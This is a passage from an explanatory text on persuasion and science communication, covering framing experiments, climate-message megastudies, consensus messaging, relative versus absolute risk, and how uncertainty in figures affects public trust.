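Each v is how good or bad a person thinks a proposal is in one respect, and each w is the weight she gives that respect. The weights add up to one. Suppose a resident rates the flood barrier at +8 for safety and −6 for cost, on a scale from −10 to +10. If she gives both equal weight, her attitude is +1, so she is slightly in favour. If a speech about drowned families raises the weight of safety to 0.7, her attitude rises to +3.8. If a speech about taxes raises the weight of cost to 0.7, it falls to −1.8. Neither speech changes her ratings of the barrier's safety or cost.

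Framing can change people's answers a great deal when a question mentions only one side of an issue. In a survey by Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault, about 85% of people said they would allow a hate group to hold a rally when the question first mentioned the importance of free speech, but only 45% did when it first mentioned the risk of violence.

Framing works only through considerations that matter to the listener. If a resident lives on a hill and rates the barrier at 0 for safety, equal weights put her attitude at −3. The speech about families can raise it to −1.8, but no amount of emphasis on safety will make her a supporter.

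Real speeches also mix emphasis with information. If someone learns from the speech about taxes that the barrier will cost twice what she thought, the speech has changed a v as well as a w. Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus tried to separate the two in a 2015 working paper and concluded that information changes opinions more than emphasis does. If they are right, some of what researchers call framing is ordinary argument, and its success is less worrying for democracy than the disease problem suggests.

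### What happens when people hear both sides

In most early experiments on emphasis, each person heard only one frame, but in a public debate people usually hear several. When Sniderman and Theriault presented both arguments about the hate group, people's answers depended more on their own values. In the flood example, a resident who hears both speeches may return to roughly equal weights and end up near +1 again.

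Chong and Druckman (2007) tested competition more thoroughly, in experiments with adults and students on limits to urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They first established which arguments people found strong. Preserving open space, for example, was a strong argument for limiting urban growth, and the economic cost was a strong argument against it. Participants then read different combinations of arguments, sometimes with one repeated. Two strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel out, and an argument's strength mattered more than how often people read it. A weak argument sometimes hurt its own side when a strong one opposed it, perhaps because the contrast made it look worse. Framing could still influence people under competition when one side had a better argument.

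In 2004, Druckman had similarly found that the effect of equivalence framing largely disappeared when people also saw the opposite wording or discussed the problem with others who had seen it.

Timing also matters. In later experiments, Chong and Druckman (2010) presented the opposing arguments days or weeks apart, and most people gave more weight to the one they had read last. This would be expected if the effect of the first had mostly faded. A campaign that speaks last may therefore have an advantage that has little to do with its framing.

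Frames have less effect on people who already know an issue well, because these people can think of the considerations a frame leaves out and may have met the frame before. A resident who has heard about drowned families every week for a year already gives safety its full weight, so one more speech in an experiment will appear to have no effect. Political scientists call this pretreatment, and it means an experiment can find no effect because the frame had already worked before the experiment began. In an experiment by Sophie Lecheler, Claes de Vreese and Slothuus (2009), frames had large effects on an issue that people considered unimportant and none on one they considered important. Frames may thus have more effect on new issues, but the next speaker is likely to find the resulting opinions easy to change.

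### The evidence from 138 political experiments

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), a meta-analysis of 138 experiments on political framing, is the broadest summary of this research. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions. The effects were small in the more realistic experiments with competing frames, and effects on behaviour were negligible. Amsalem and Zoizner concluded that politicians and other elites can influence citizens by framing issues, but within limits.

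The result for behaviour fits the ladder of outcomes described earlier, since expressing support for the barrier is easier than spending an evening at the council meeting. Experiments that measure only attitudes will therefore overstate how useful framing is to a campaigner who needs people to turn up.

Such experiments may still show which of two messages is better. O'Keefe (2013) compared 29 meta-analyses covering 13 ways of varying a message and found that the advantage of one type of message over another was about the same for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This doesn't contradict Amsalem and Zoizner if the advantages are small on every outcome. A cheap test on attitudes could identify the better of two leaflets, but it would be little help in predicting how many people either leaflet would bring to the meeting.

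### Matching a frame to the audience's values

Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to the audience's values, even if the position's usual supporters appeal to different ones. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who developed the technique, started from the theory that American liberals base moral judgements mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. Environmental campaigners tend to be liberal and to talk about harm. In a 2013 experiment, Feinberg and Willer showed people a message that described pollution as contamination, which appeals to purity, and found that conservatives then supported environmental protection about as much as liberals did.

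When Feinberg and Willer (2015) asked people to write an argument to persuade their political opponents, fewer than one in ten appealed to their opponents' values. They also found that conservatives were more open to same-sex marriage when the argument described gay couples as proud and patriotic Americans. Voelkel and colleagues (2023) later found that a fictional candidate with progressive economic policies won more support from conservatives and moderates by talking about family, patriotism and tradition than by talking about equality.

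The results of these experiments have several possible explanations. The listener may find that the policy serves a value she cares about, as the theory holds. She may also conclude that the speaker is someone like her, in which case the same words could fail if they came from someone she knows is on the other side. Or the reframed message may contain an argument she had not heard. A communicator needs to know which explanation is right, because only the first is a reason to study the audience's moral values.

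In the largest test so far, the British chatbot experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues described earlier, facts worked best and moral reframing did worse than a plain instruction to persuade. The experiment compared strategies with one another, so moral reframing may still have some effect. It also tested conversations about British politics, while most of the favourable results come from short American texts. Still, it suggests that a speaker with good evidence should not give up much of it to make room for appeals to loyalty or purity. The climate change trials in the next section compare frames more directly.

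Moral reframing can also be dishonest. A secular scientist can truthfully tell a church group that a cleaner river would fit its belief in caring for creation, but if she pretends to share that belief, she fails the test for honest emphasis.

### What to expect from a choice of frame

A frame is most likely to matter when the options are closely matched, the issue is new to the audience and nobody argues against the frame. A ballot question or a consent form can meet all three conditions, so the people who write them should state both the gains and the losses and check whether a different wording changes the answers. A public campaign about a long-running dispute meets few, if any, of these conditions. Its organisers can expect a good frame to improve what people say about the issue for a while, but they should not count on it to get people to attend a meeting or to keep working after an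 opponent replies competently.

The council explaining its flood barrier can usefully choose which true and relevant reason to present first. Interviews may show that residents already worry about floods but have never heard that the barrier would lower their insurance premiums. Telling them would give them a new reason to consider, which will probably achieve more than replacing the word "flood". Before printing the leaflet, the council could test it on people who also read the opponents' leaflet, since most voters will see both.

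## Head-to-head trials of climate messages

Most framing experiments test one or two messages at a time, which is little help to a campaigner choosing among ten. Climate researchers have done the most to compare rival messages directly, with about 112,000 people taking part in four recent megastudies.

### The ten most-cited messages

Researchers may cite a message often because it was early or ingenious, so frequent citation is weak evidence that it works. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) began with five replication studies of three highly cited strategies, which involved 3,216 people and found only limited evidence that the strategies were persuasive. It then compared the ten most-cited strategies in a megastudy of 13,544 Americans. The journal reviewed the plan and accepted it in principle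 in August 2023, before the results existed, so it could not later reject the paper for having uninteresting findings.

Six of the ten messages improved several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that messages about the scientific consensus did most to convince people that the world had warmed over the past century. According to ScienceUpFirst's summary of the megastudy, the most successful message combined the consensus with "inoculation", here a warning about fake debates staged to make scientists look divided. An appeal to keep American land pure also did well.

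Democrats and Republicans responded to the messages about equally. This doesn't fit well with moral reframing, which predicts that a message matching conservative values will move conservatives more than liberals. The appeal to purity may work because most Americans like their national parks. The trial can't show why any of the messages worked, because the best ones changed several possible causes at once. The most effective message, for example, combined consensus with inoculation, so it's unclear which contributed more.

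### Eleven interventions in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of changing people's minds about the climate, chosen from 36 proposed by researchers around the world. Each took about five minutes at most. The final sample was 59,440 people in 63 countries, and the control group read a passage from a literary text.

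Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes. They also said whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could complete up to eight pages of a tedious task that involved picking out certain numbers, and the researchers paid for one tree for each page completed. The last measure matters most because it took some effort and got real trees planted.

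| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, 0 to 100 | Making climate change feel closer to home | 2.3 points |
| Policy support, 0 to 100 | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future, about one's own efforts for the climate | 2.6 points |
| Willingness to share | Reading "doom and gloom" about the consequences | 12.1% |
| Trees planted | None | None, and several interventions reduced it |

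All three winning interventions appeared to reduce tree planting. This may be because the interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, and people who have already spent five minutes writing a letter may want to finish the survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five other interventions seemed to increase planting, including a message about the scientific consensus. But this analysis was exploratory, and people who spend longer on a task may differ from those who rush it. The measure also had little room to rise, because about half the participants completed all eight pages. Planting may also have fallen because a vivid account of the danger makes planting a few trees seem pointless.

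The gloomy text also seemed to lower support for climate policy among people who already had doubts about climate change. If it did, it is an exception to Albarracín's statement that appeals to fear never backfire. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers had to estimate what people believed before the experiment. The letter was the only intervention that raised policy support at nearly every level of prior belief.

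Vlasceanu and colleagues put their data online so that campaigners can look up the best intervention for a particular country or group. The consensus message, for example, raised policy support by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. The Romanian result is too uncertain for a campaigner there to rely on, because the sample had 411 people in twelve groups, or about 34 in each. If policy support has a standard deviation of 20 points, chance will often shift the difference between two such groups by 5 points in either direction. Testing 11 interventions in 63 countries also gives 693 such comparisons, and some will show large effects by chance. The researchers advise testing such results locally before acting on them.

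### A more hopeful trial among believers

Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 interventions on 7,624 Americans and got much more encouraging results. Six made people more willing to act, for example by driving less, eating less meat or volunteering. The most effective asked people to imagine living through a disaster that climate action could have prevented, and the letter to a child was a close second. People who wrote a comment on why climate headlines mattered to someone they knew were 16% more willing to share such headlines than the control group.

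The results differ from the global trial's partly because of the sample. Sinclair and colleagues recruited only people who said they believed in climate change, and the sample leaned liberal, so the messages only had to persuade them to act.

The trial also measured intentions, so participants could say they would fly "a lot less" without yet giving anything up, whereas people in the global trial had to work for every tree. Most of the exercises had people write about the climate, while the control group went straight to the questions. After describing their own ruined future, for example, participants could guess which answers the researchers hoped for, and may also have wanted to sound consistent with what they had written.

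Sinclair and colleagues also tested the letter later than the control group they compared it with, which weakens the result. They tested the control group and 14 of the interventions in February 2024, and the letter and two others in June. A change in the news or in who signed up could account for part of the difference between those three interventions and the control group.

Loh and Ren warned that the interventions might backfire among people who deny climate change. In their *Reply to Loh and Ren* (2025), Sinclair and colleagues put the excluded participants back into the analysis and found no significant backfire. None of the 17 interventions had a significant effect on people with strong doubts. Few such people had taken part, so modest effects in either direction remain possible.

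In this trial, information about carbon footprints convinced people that changing their habits would help, but it did not make them intend to change. This result matters because many organisations, including the US Environmental Protection Agency and the World Wildlife Fund, promote calculators that show people their carbon footprint. If an intervention can't shift even the intentions of sympathetic people who have just finished it, there is little reason to expect it to change their behaviour.

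### Donations and letters to representatives

Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*, tried to measure more of what people actually do. Their 31,324 participants roughly matched the US population in age, gender, race and ethnicity. Participants received one of 17 interventions or none, and could then donate money to environmental organisations or write to their representative. The researchers delivered the letters. Most other outcomes were still promises, such as to attend a climate march.

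The most effective message overall described successful campaigns and told people that taking part would make them happier. It raised an index of public advocacy, which included joining a group's mailing list or promising to attend a march, by 10 percentage points (d = 0.30), and raised political advocacy by 6 points. Follow-up experiments suggested that each of the message's two elements contributed.

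This result supports the idea, untested in the research on fear appeals, that people who can't remove a danger themselves need to hear how others have influenced those who can. A message that combined frightening predictions with possible solutions did less well. But a communicator who borrows the winning approach should take care not to mislead, because a list of victories can leave readers thinking that most campaigns succeed.

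An appeal to protect the purity of America's natural treasures increased real donations the most, raising the average by about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10 (d = 0.18). A message that presented protecting the environment as patriotic increased letter writing the most. It raised the odds that someone would write by 27%, which would take the share of people writing from 41% to about 47%.

Voelkel and colleagues also tested an appeal to purity and found no effect on donations. Their groups were probably large enough to detect an effect of d = 0.18, so chance is not the most likely explanation. Goldwert and colleagues had participants write about whether nature should stay "pure, pristine, and sacred", which may have involved them more than reading alone. Goldwert and colleagues also picked the most effective of 17 candidates for raising donations in an exploratory analysis, which tends to exaggerate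 the effect of the one picked. Until someone repeats the result, it is safer to conclude only that a short message can sometimes raise donations a little.

### Telling people that scientists agree

The message that did best in Voelkel and colleagues' trial, the consensus message, has also been studied the longest. A consensus message states how many experts agree on a finding, usually in the single sentence "97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening". It is true, easy to remember and inexpensive to spread, and most people underestimate how many scientists agree.

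Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the gateway belief model to explain how the sentence might change people's views on policy. As *The gateway (mis)belief model* describes it, the process is a causal chain:

1. People learn that more scientists agree than they had thought.
2. They then become more convinced that climate change is real and that humans cause it, and they worry about it more.
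3. Because they believe and worry more, they support public action more strongly.

In this model, the first belief, that scientists agree about climate change, is the "gateway" to the others. Earlier surveys had shown that people who perceive more agreement among scientists also tend to support climate policy, but that is only a correlation. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015) was the first direct experimental test of the model, and its results appeared to support it.

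In a 2017 reanalysis of the data, Kahan pointed out that people who read the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. The original researchers replied that a message can have an indirect effect, through perceived consensus, even when the overall difference is too small to detect.

That is true, but the reply depends on a weak point in the design. The experiment randomly assigned who read the message, so the link from message to worry is causal, but it did not randomise how worried people became. People who love nature may both worry more and favour stricter laws, so a correlation between worry and support does not prove that raising someone's worry would raise their support.

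Kahan's other objection came from his theory of cultural cognition. In a 2011 experiment with Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman, he had found that people were more likely to regard a scientist as an expert when the scientist's conclusions suited their group's values. A conservative who hears that 97% of climate scientists agree might therefore decide that climate scientists are not real experts. On this account, the message should fail with the people it is meant for and could even drive them further from the scientists' view.

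*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* provides evidence on both objections. In the summer of 2023, 10,527 people guessed what percentage of climate scientists agree. One group then read the classic sentence, a second read the same sentence plus a statement that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, and a control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing twice a day. After a short distraction about a science fiction film, participants guessed again and answered questions about their own views.

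| Outcome | Effect of the classic message (d) |
|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 |
| Worry | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

The effect is smaller for outcomes further removed from what the message states. Even the 0.47 may be partly a test of memory, since people had read the correct number a few minutes earlier. The extra line about a crisis added nothing to belief, worry or support, perhaps because people already guessed that 84% of climate scientists see a crisis, close to the actual 88%.

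These results count against the prediction that the message will fail with hostile audiences. People on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their guesses more than others did, mainly because they had started further from the truth. Cultural cognition may still have a small effect, because among people who started with the same guess, those on the left were likely to change it further.

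Kahan's doubt about policy support holds up better. The effect of 0.02 is too small to distinguish from zero, although this does not refute the gateway model, which predicts only a small effect at the end of the chain. Suppose the message raises perceived agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. Suppose also that each standard deviation of perceived agreement raises belief by 0.2, and each standard deviation of belief raises support by 0.4. The effect on support is then

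0.47 × 0.2 × 0.4 ≈ 0.04

The last two figures are invented, but they are not low. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.04, researchers would need about 10,000 people in each group, and the 27-country test had about 3,500. The researchers also did not measure people's other beliefs before the message, so they could not test the chain. The gateway may exist, but reading the message once changes people's other beliefs very little.

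The sample limits these conclusions too. The researchers recruited mostly through social media and mailing lists, and about two-thirds of the participants had a university degree. Before seeing any message, they guessed on average that 85% of climate scientists agreed, which left little to correct. The message might do more for people who think scientists are evenly split.

Nearly all of this research took place on screens. In *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026), research assistants instead went to people's homes in the United States and read a script in brief doorstep conversations. The consensus message shifted beliefs there too, which is encouraging because a person at the door can be distracted or annoyed in ways that a paid survey participant usually isn't. But only 158 people took part, about 80 in each of two groups. With groups that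 small, researchers would usually miss any effect smaller than about d = 0.3, so the result is better evidence that the message can work in person than of how well it works.

### What recurs across the trials

| Trial | Participants | Largest gains in attitudes or promises | Costly behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voelkel and colleagues | 13,544 Americans | 1 to 4 points on attitudes | No effect on donations |
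| Vlasceanu and colleagues | 59,440 people in 63 countries | 2 to 3 points on belief and policy support, 12.1% on sharing | Tree planting unchanged or lower |
| Sinclair and colleagues | 7,624 Americans who believe in climate change | 16% on willingness to share | Not measured |
| Goldwert and colleagues | 31,324 Americans | 10 points on public advocacy | Small gains in donations and letters |

Sharing is easier to increase than belief or policy support, probably because it takes little effort and most people have no firm view about whether to share a particular fact. Effects on behaviour that takes effort or money are small, absent or occasionally negative. The most effective message also depends on the outcome measured, most clearly in the global trial, where the gloomy text was best for sharing and among the worst for planting trees. Goldwert told The Stanford Daily, in *Collective climate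 action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), that campaigners have to be specific about what they are trying to change.

Some messages have done well in more than one trial. Appeals to the purity of American nature worked in both trials that drew on the general American public. The letter to a child did well in the global trial and among American believers. But when Goldwert and colleagues used it as a benchmark, other interventions beat it on most outcomes, and its effect on public advocacy was no longer significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

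The trials give less consistent evidence about why messages work. In the global trial, making climate change feel closer strengthened belief the most, but in Sinclair and colleagues' trial, the exercises that most strengthened intentions did not make it feel any closer. Experts also find it hard to predict the results. In a forecasting study linked to the global trial, academics predicted effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group accurately predicted effects on tree planting. Campaign teams therefore have reason to test a message even when they are confident it will work.

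### One message and years of campaigning

Campaigners can fairly object that nobody expects one paragraph to change a country. Voelkel compared short messages to physical therapy sessions, which patients must continue to stay better. The trials measure the effect of one more message on people who have heard about climate change for decades, so this earlier exposure, called pretreatment, may hide much of what past campaigns achieved.

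Repetition could make up for some of the fading. *Communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* found that 40% of the effect of a consensus message remained after 26 days. Suppose each reading of a message raises support by 2 points and 40% of any gain survives for four weeks. Someone who reads it every four weeks will eventually be about 3.3 points above her starting level just after each reading (2 + 0.8 + 0.32 + …) and 1.3 points above just before the next. If she reads it every week and the gains fade at the same rate, she will eventually be nearly 10 points above her starting level just after each reading.

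This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the twentieth reading works as well as the first. In the 27-country test, the message did less to correct the beliefs of people who already knew it. A real audience also hears opposing messages. But a long campaign can have effects that no survey experiment captures, such as giving supporters a reason to meet or persuading a newspaper to cover the subject regularly.

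A few longer experiments give some idea of the effect of repeating messages. In *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment*, participants recorded their daily actions in an app, and some received moral arguments for climate action. Those who received the arguments recorded civic and political actions, such as discussing the climate or joining a campaign group, at a 34% higher rate than the control group. They recorded at least one such action on about 18 of the 56 days, compared with 16 in the control group. This effect is larger than most single messages have had on behaviour, but the participants reported their own actions and had agreed to use a climate app for two months.

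Castiglione, Brick and colleagues (2026), in *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators*, gave Dutch university students six weeks of interactive lessons. They reported increases in advocacy and activism, and followed the students for three months. But the study was small, with 31 students in the course and 27 in the control group. Few members of the public would sit through a course that long.

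Vlasceanu and colleagues instead took the small effects as a sign that governments might need to act before public opinion changes, since average support for climate policies in the 63 countries they studied was already 72 out of 100. Voelkel's team plans to test its best messages outside surveys. Robb Willer, a senior member of that team, has said he is open to finding that psychological techniques do little to change public opinion on climate change, in which case he thinks people should work on other approaches.

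## Stating numbers, uncertainty and technical terms

The climate trials compared whole messages and mostly found small effects on opinion. How a message states its figures can matter more, at least for what people understand, because readers may take a correct figure to mean something quite different from what the scientist meant.

### Relative and absolute risk: the 1995 pill warning

In October 1995 the British Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that third-generation contraceptive pills doubled the risk of potentially fatal blood clots in the legs or lungs. *Statistical illiteracy undermines informed shared decision making* (Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, 2008) gives the figures behind the warning. About 1 in every 7,000 women who took second-generation pills had a clot, compared with about 2 in 7,000 who took third-generation pills.

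relative increase = (2/7,000 − 1/7,000) / (1/7,000) = 100%

absolute increase = 2/7,000 − 1/7,000 = 1/7,000, or about 0.014 percentage points

Both figures are correct, but the relative one leaves out the starting level. A 100% increase could also mean a rise from 1,000 to 2,000 in every 7,000 women, which would be a disaster.

Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in the following year, at a cost to the National Health Service of about £46 million. Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011) found that after the warning, conceptions rose by about 7%, abortions by 9% and births by 6–7%. Scientific American's *Knowing Your Chances* points out that pregnancy causes more clots than third-generation pills do, so many women ended up with a higher risk of a clot.

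*The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* (1997) found that women who were on the pill at the time were no more likely than in the previous year to be without a prescription six months later. The main change was a switch from newer pills to older ones, which complicates the usual account that women panicked and gave up the pill. Some women may still have stopped for a few weeks, or switched in a way that left them unprotected, and the paper recommended that future warnings mention this danger. If some did, the absolute risk would have helped, but women also needed clear instructions on how to change pills.

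The danger was also real. Hollander's *Most Refined Analysis to Date Confirms Link* describes a later study of a large British database that found the same link. After women moved away from the newer pills, fewer pill users had clots than the researchers would otherwise have expected. Small absolute risks add up across a population. If a million women take the newer pill instead of the older one, about 143 more will have a clot. A regulator has reason to care about that number, while a woman deciding for herself may care more about her own added risk of 1 in 7,000.

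Relative figures can exaggerate benefits as well as dangers. Doctors and health campaigns often say that breast screening cuts deaths from breast cancer by 25%, which means about 3 women in 1,000 die of it instead of 4. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer cite a review of experiments in which patients and some doctors viewed a treatment more favourably when they read the relative reduction.

Absolute figures can mislead too if the speaker picks the time period that suits their case. A flood with a 1% chance in any one year has a 26% chance of occurring at least once during a thirty-year mortgage (1 − 0.99³⁰). An opponent of a flood barrier will prefer the first figure and a supporter the second, so an honest leaflet gives both.

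*Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* notes that higher survival rates with cancer screening do not imply longer lives. Suppose a man will die of cancer at 70 whatever his doctors do. If they find it at 67 because he has symptoms, he dies within five years of diagnosis, but if screening finds it at 60, he counts as a five-year survivor. Screening a group of such men at 60 would raise their five-year survival rate from 0% to 100% without extending anyone's life.

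### What a positive test result means

Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer also describe an experiment in which 48 experienced doctors had to interpret a screening test for bowel cancer. Half of them received the information as conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one thing given another. They read that 0.3% of people have the disease, that the test is positive in 50% of people who have it, and that it is also positive in 3% of people who don't. The doctors then estimated how likely someone with a positive result is to have cancer. The correct calculation is

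(0.003 × 0.50) / (0.003 × 0.50 + 0.997 × 0.03) ≈ 0.048

The doctors' answers ranged from 1% to 99%. Their most common mistake was to answer 50%, which confuses the chance of a positive test given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive test. The other doctors received the same facts as natural frequencies, which are counts of people within a single group:

1. Of 10,000 people, 30 have bowel cancer.
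2. Of these 30, 15 test positive.
3. Of the 9,970 without cancer, about 300 also test positive.

Altogether 315 people test positive and 15 of them have cancer, so the chance that someone who tests positive has cancer is 15/315, or about 4.8%. Most of the doctors in this group got it right. Natural frequencies make the problem easier because the counts already reflect how rare the disease is, whereas someone working with percentages has to remember to multiply by the disease's prevalence.

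Most people do worse than those doctors. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 4% of participants solved such problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Their own experiment suggests one reason the second figure is so low: many people turned the counts back into probabilities and then couldn't find the answer. A diagram that splits the group into branches can help. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 6% of answers were correct with probabilities in a text, 42% with frequencies in a text and 60% with a tree of frequencies.

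People may not notice that they have misunderstood. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody who saw percentages interpreted the results correctly, compared with almost 30% of those who saw frequencies, yet both groups found the information about equally useful. A clinic therefore can't rely on patients to complain about a confusing leaflet. It can also spare them the calculation by printing, for example, that 15 of every 315 people with a positive result have cancer.

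### Words for probabilities

Many scientists write "likely" or "possible" instead of giving numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, assigns such words fixed ranges of probability. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether readers understand the words as intended. They showed 223 people from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked for the lowest and highest probabilities the scientists could have meant. The table gives the share of people whose whole range fell within the IPCC's.

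| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Readers without the official scale | Readers who could consult it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 8% | 16% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 5% | 8% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% | Not tested | Not tested |

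This standard is strict, since a reader who took "very likely" to mean 85–95% would fail it. Some sentences were also needlessly hard. To get enough examples of "unlikely", the researchers rewrote a few so that readers had to interpret double negatives, such as it being "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent".

People's best estimates nevertheless had the same problem and were consistently too close to 50%. According to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), members of the public took "very likely" to mean 62% on average. This may be partly because the right answer is above 90%, which leaves careless readers little room to guess too high, so their errors pull the average down. Whatever the cause, many readers come away with a much weaker warning than the scientists intended.

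Printing the number beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", helps readers interpret it as intended. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a test of this with almost 11,000 people in 17 languages. Adding the numbers raised the share of estimates of "very likely" that matched the official meaning from about 19% to 37%. Readers also distinguished the terms better, and their interpretations varied less across languages. Most estimates still fell outside the official range, perhaps because some people gave their own opinion of the forecast instead of the scientists'.

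Budescu also wants the IPCC to redefine its terms to fit ordinary usage, in which "very likely" covers a wider range than 90–100%. Readers' interpretations would then match the scale more often, but anyone comparing an old report with a new one would have to remember which definition applied. Printing the number avoids this problem.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

A scientist who gives a range instead of one figure may worry about looking incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, some participants read only that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or were told that there was some uncertainty and the number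 "could be somewhat higher or lower". Later experiments used other formats and a more contested subject, migration. The table shows the combined effects (d) of stating uncertainty compared with not stating it.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

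Giving a range thus slightly reduced trust in the number and hardly affected trust in its source. Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, because an uncertain estimate is less reliable than an exact count. The verbal statement reduced trust more, probably because it left people to guess how far off the figure might be, whereas the range would have told them that the error was at most about 5%. Adding "estimated" or "around" didn't reduce trust, but it didn't effectively disclose uncertainty either, since people who read these words thought the number was just as certain as those who saw it alone.

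Van der Bles and colleagues then tested the idea on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of an article about jobs saw the unemployment rate as "3.9%", as "an estimated 3.9%", or as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", and 1,531 of them answered a survey. Those who saw the range thought the figure was slightly less certain (d = 0.19), but they trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist as much as the others did. These readers already thought well of the statisticians, and the range was narrow, so the result may not hold for a distrusted agency that reports a wide range.

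Later studies have mostly had similar results. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 10,519 people about Covid-19 statistics and found that giving a range slightly reduced trust in the number but did not change trust in the source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Of these experiments, 23 showed no effect either way. Only seven were free of major flaws, though these gave the same result. Most of the 28 also used invented communicators, whom participants had no history of trusting or distrusting.

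An average effect near zero can hide opposite reactions. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, predicted that admitting uncertainty would reduce people's trust in findings that agreed with their beliefs and increase it in findings that contradicted them. They found this pattern on both topics they tested. A campaigner who admits doubts may therefore lose some trust among supporters and gain some among opponents. In the migration experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, by contrast, people's attitudes to migration did not affect how they reacted. Strydhorst and Landrum (2026), in *Too sure or not sure enough?*, suggest that knowledgeable readers' trust may depend on whether scientists express about as much uncertainty as those readers find acceptable.

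Almost all these experiments measured trust within minutes, but the harm from overconfidence comes later. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) reports that some experts think officials overstated their confidence during the pandemic and lost trust when the evidence changed. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment that supports this. When people learned that a Covid-19 vaccine worked less well than a government representative had said, their trust in the representative generally fell, but it fell less if the first message had admitted uncertainty. A scientist who expects to revise an estimate is therefore probably better off admitting uncertainty, even if people trust the number slightly less at first.

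Most of this evidence concerns present facts, such as how many people are out of work, but warnings usually concern the future. *Dealing With Uncertain Futures* (Filler, Barkela and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on forecasts and models, also concluded that laypeople cope best with uncertainty when it is expressed in numbers. Policymakers, however, often ignore confidence intervals (see "Getting evidence used by policymakers").

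### When the experts disagree

A hydrologist who says that the chance of a flood is between 1% and 3% a year is admitting uncertainty about the number. If residents hear that one hydrologist says 1%, another says 3%, and each thinks the other is wrong, they have a reason to doubt the experts themselves, because at least one must be mistaken and residents can't tell which.

Audiences react differently to different kinds of uncertainty. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) examined 48 experiments and found that most of the harmful effects came from those that presented uncertainty as disagreement or conflict among scientists. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility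 (d = 0.09), while reporting a lack of consensus had a negative effect (d = −0.12). Both effects are tiny, so one public disagreement is unlikely to do scientists serious harm.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment in which experts seemed less credible when they split evenly over whether studies linked aluminium to Alzheimer's disease than when they all agreed that the matter was uncertain. But disagreement does not always reduce trust. In another experiment it reviews, people trusted the medical profession more when outside researchers pointed out a study's uncertainties than when the study's own scientists did, perhaps because outside criticism suggests that a system of checks is working.

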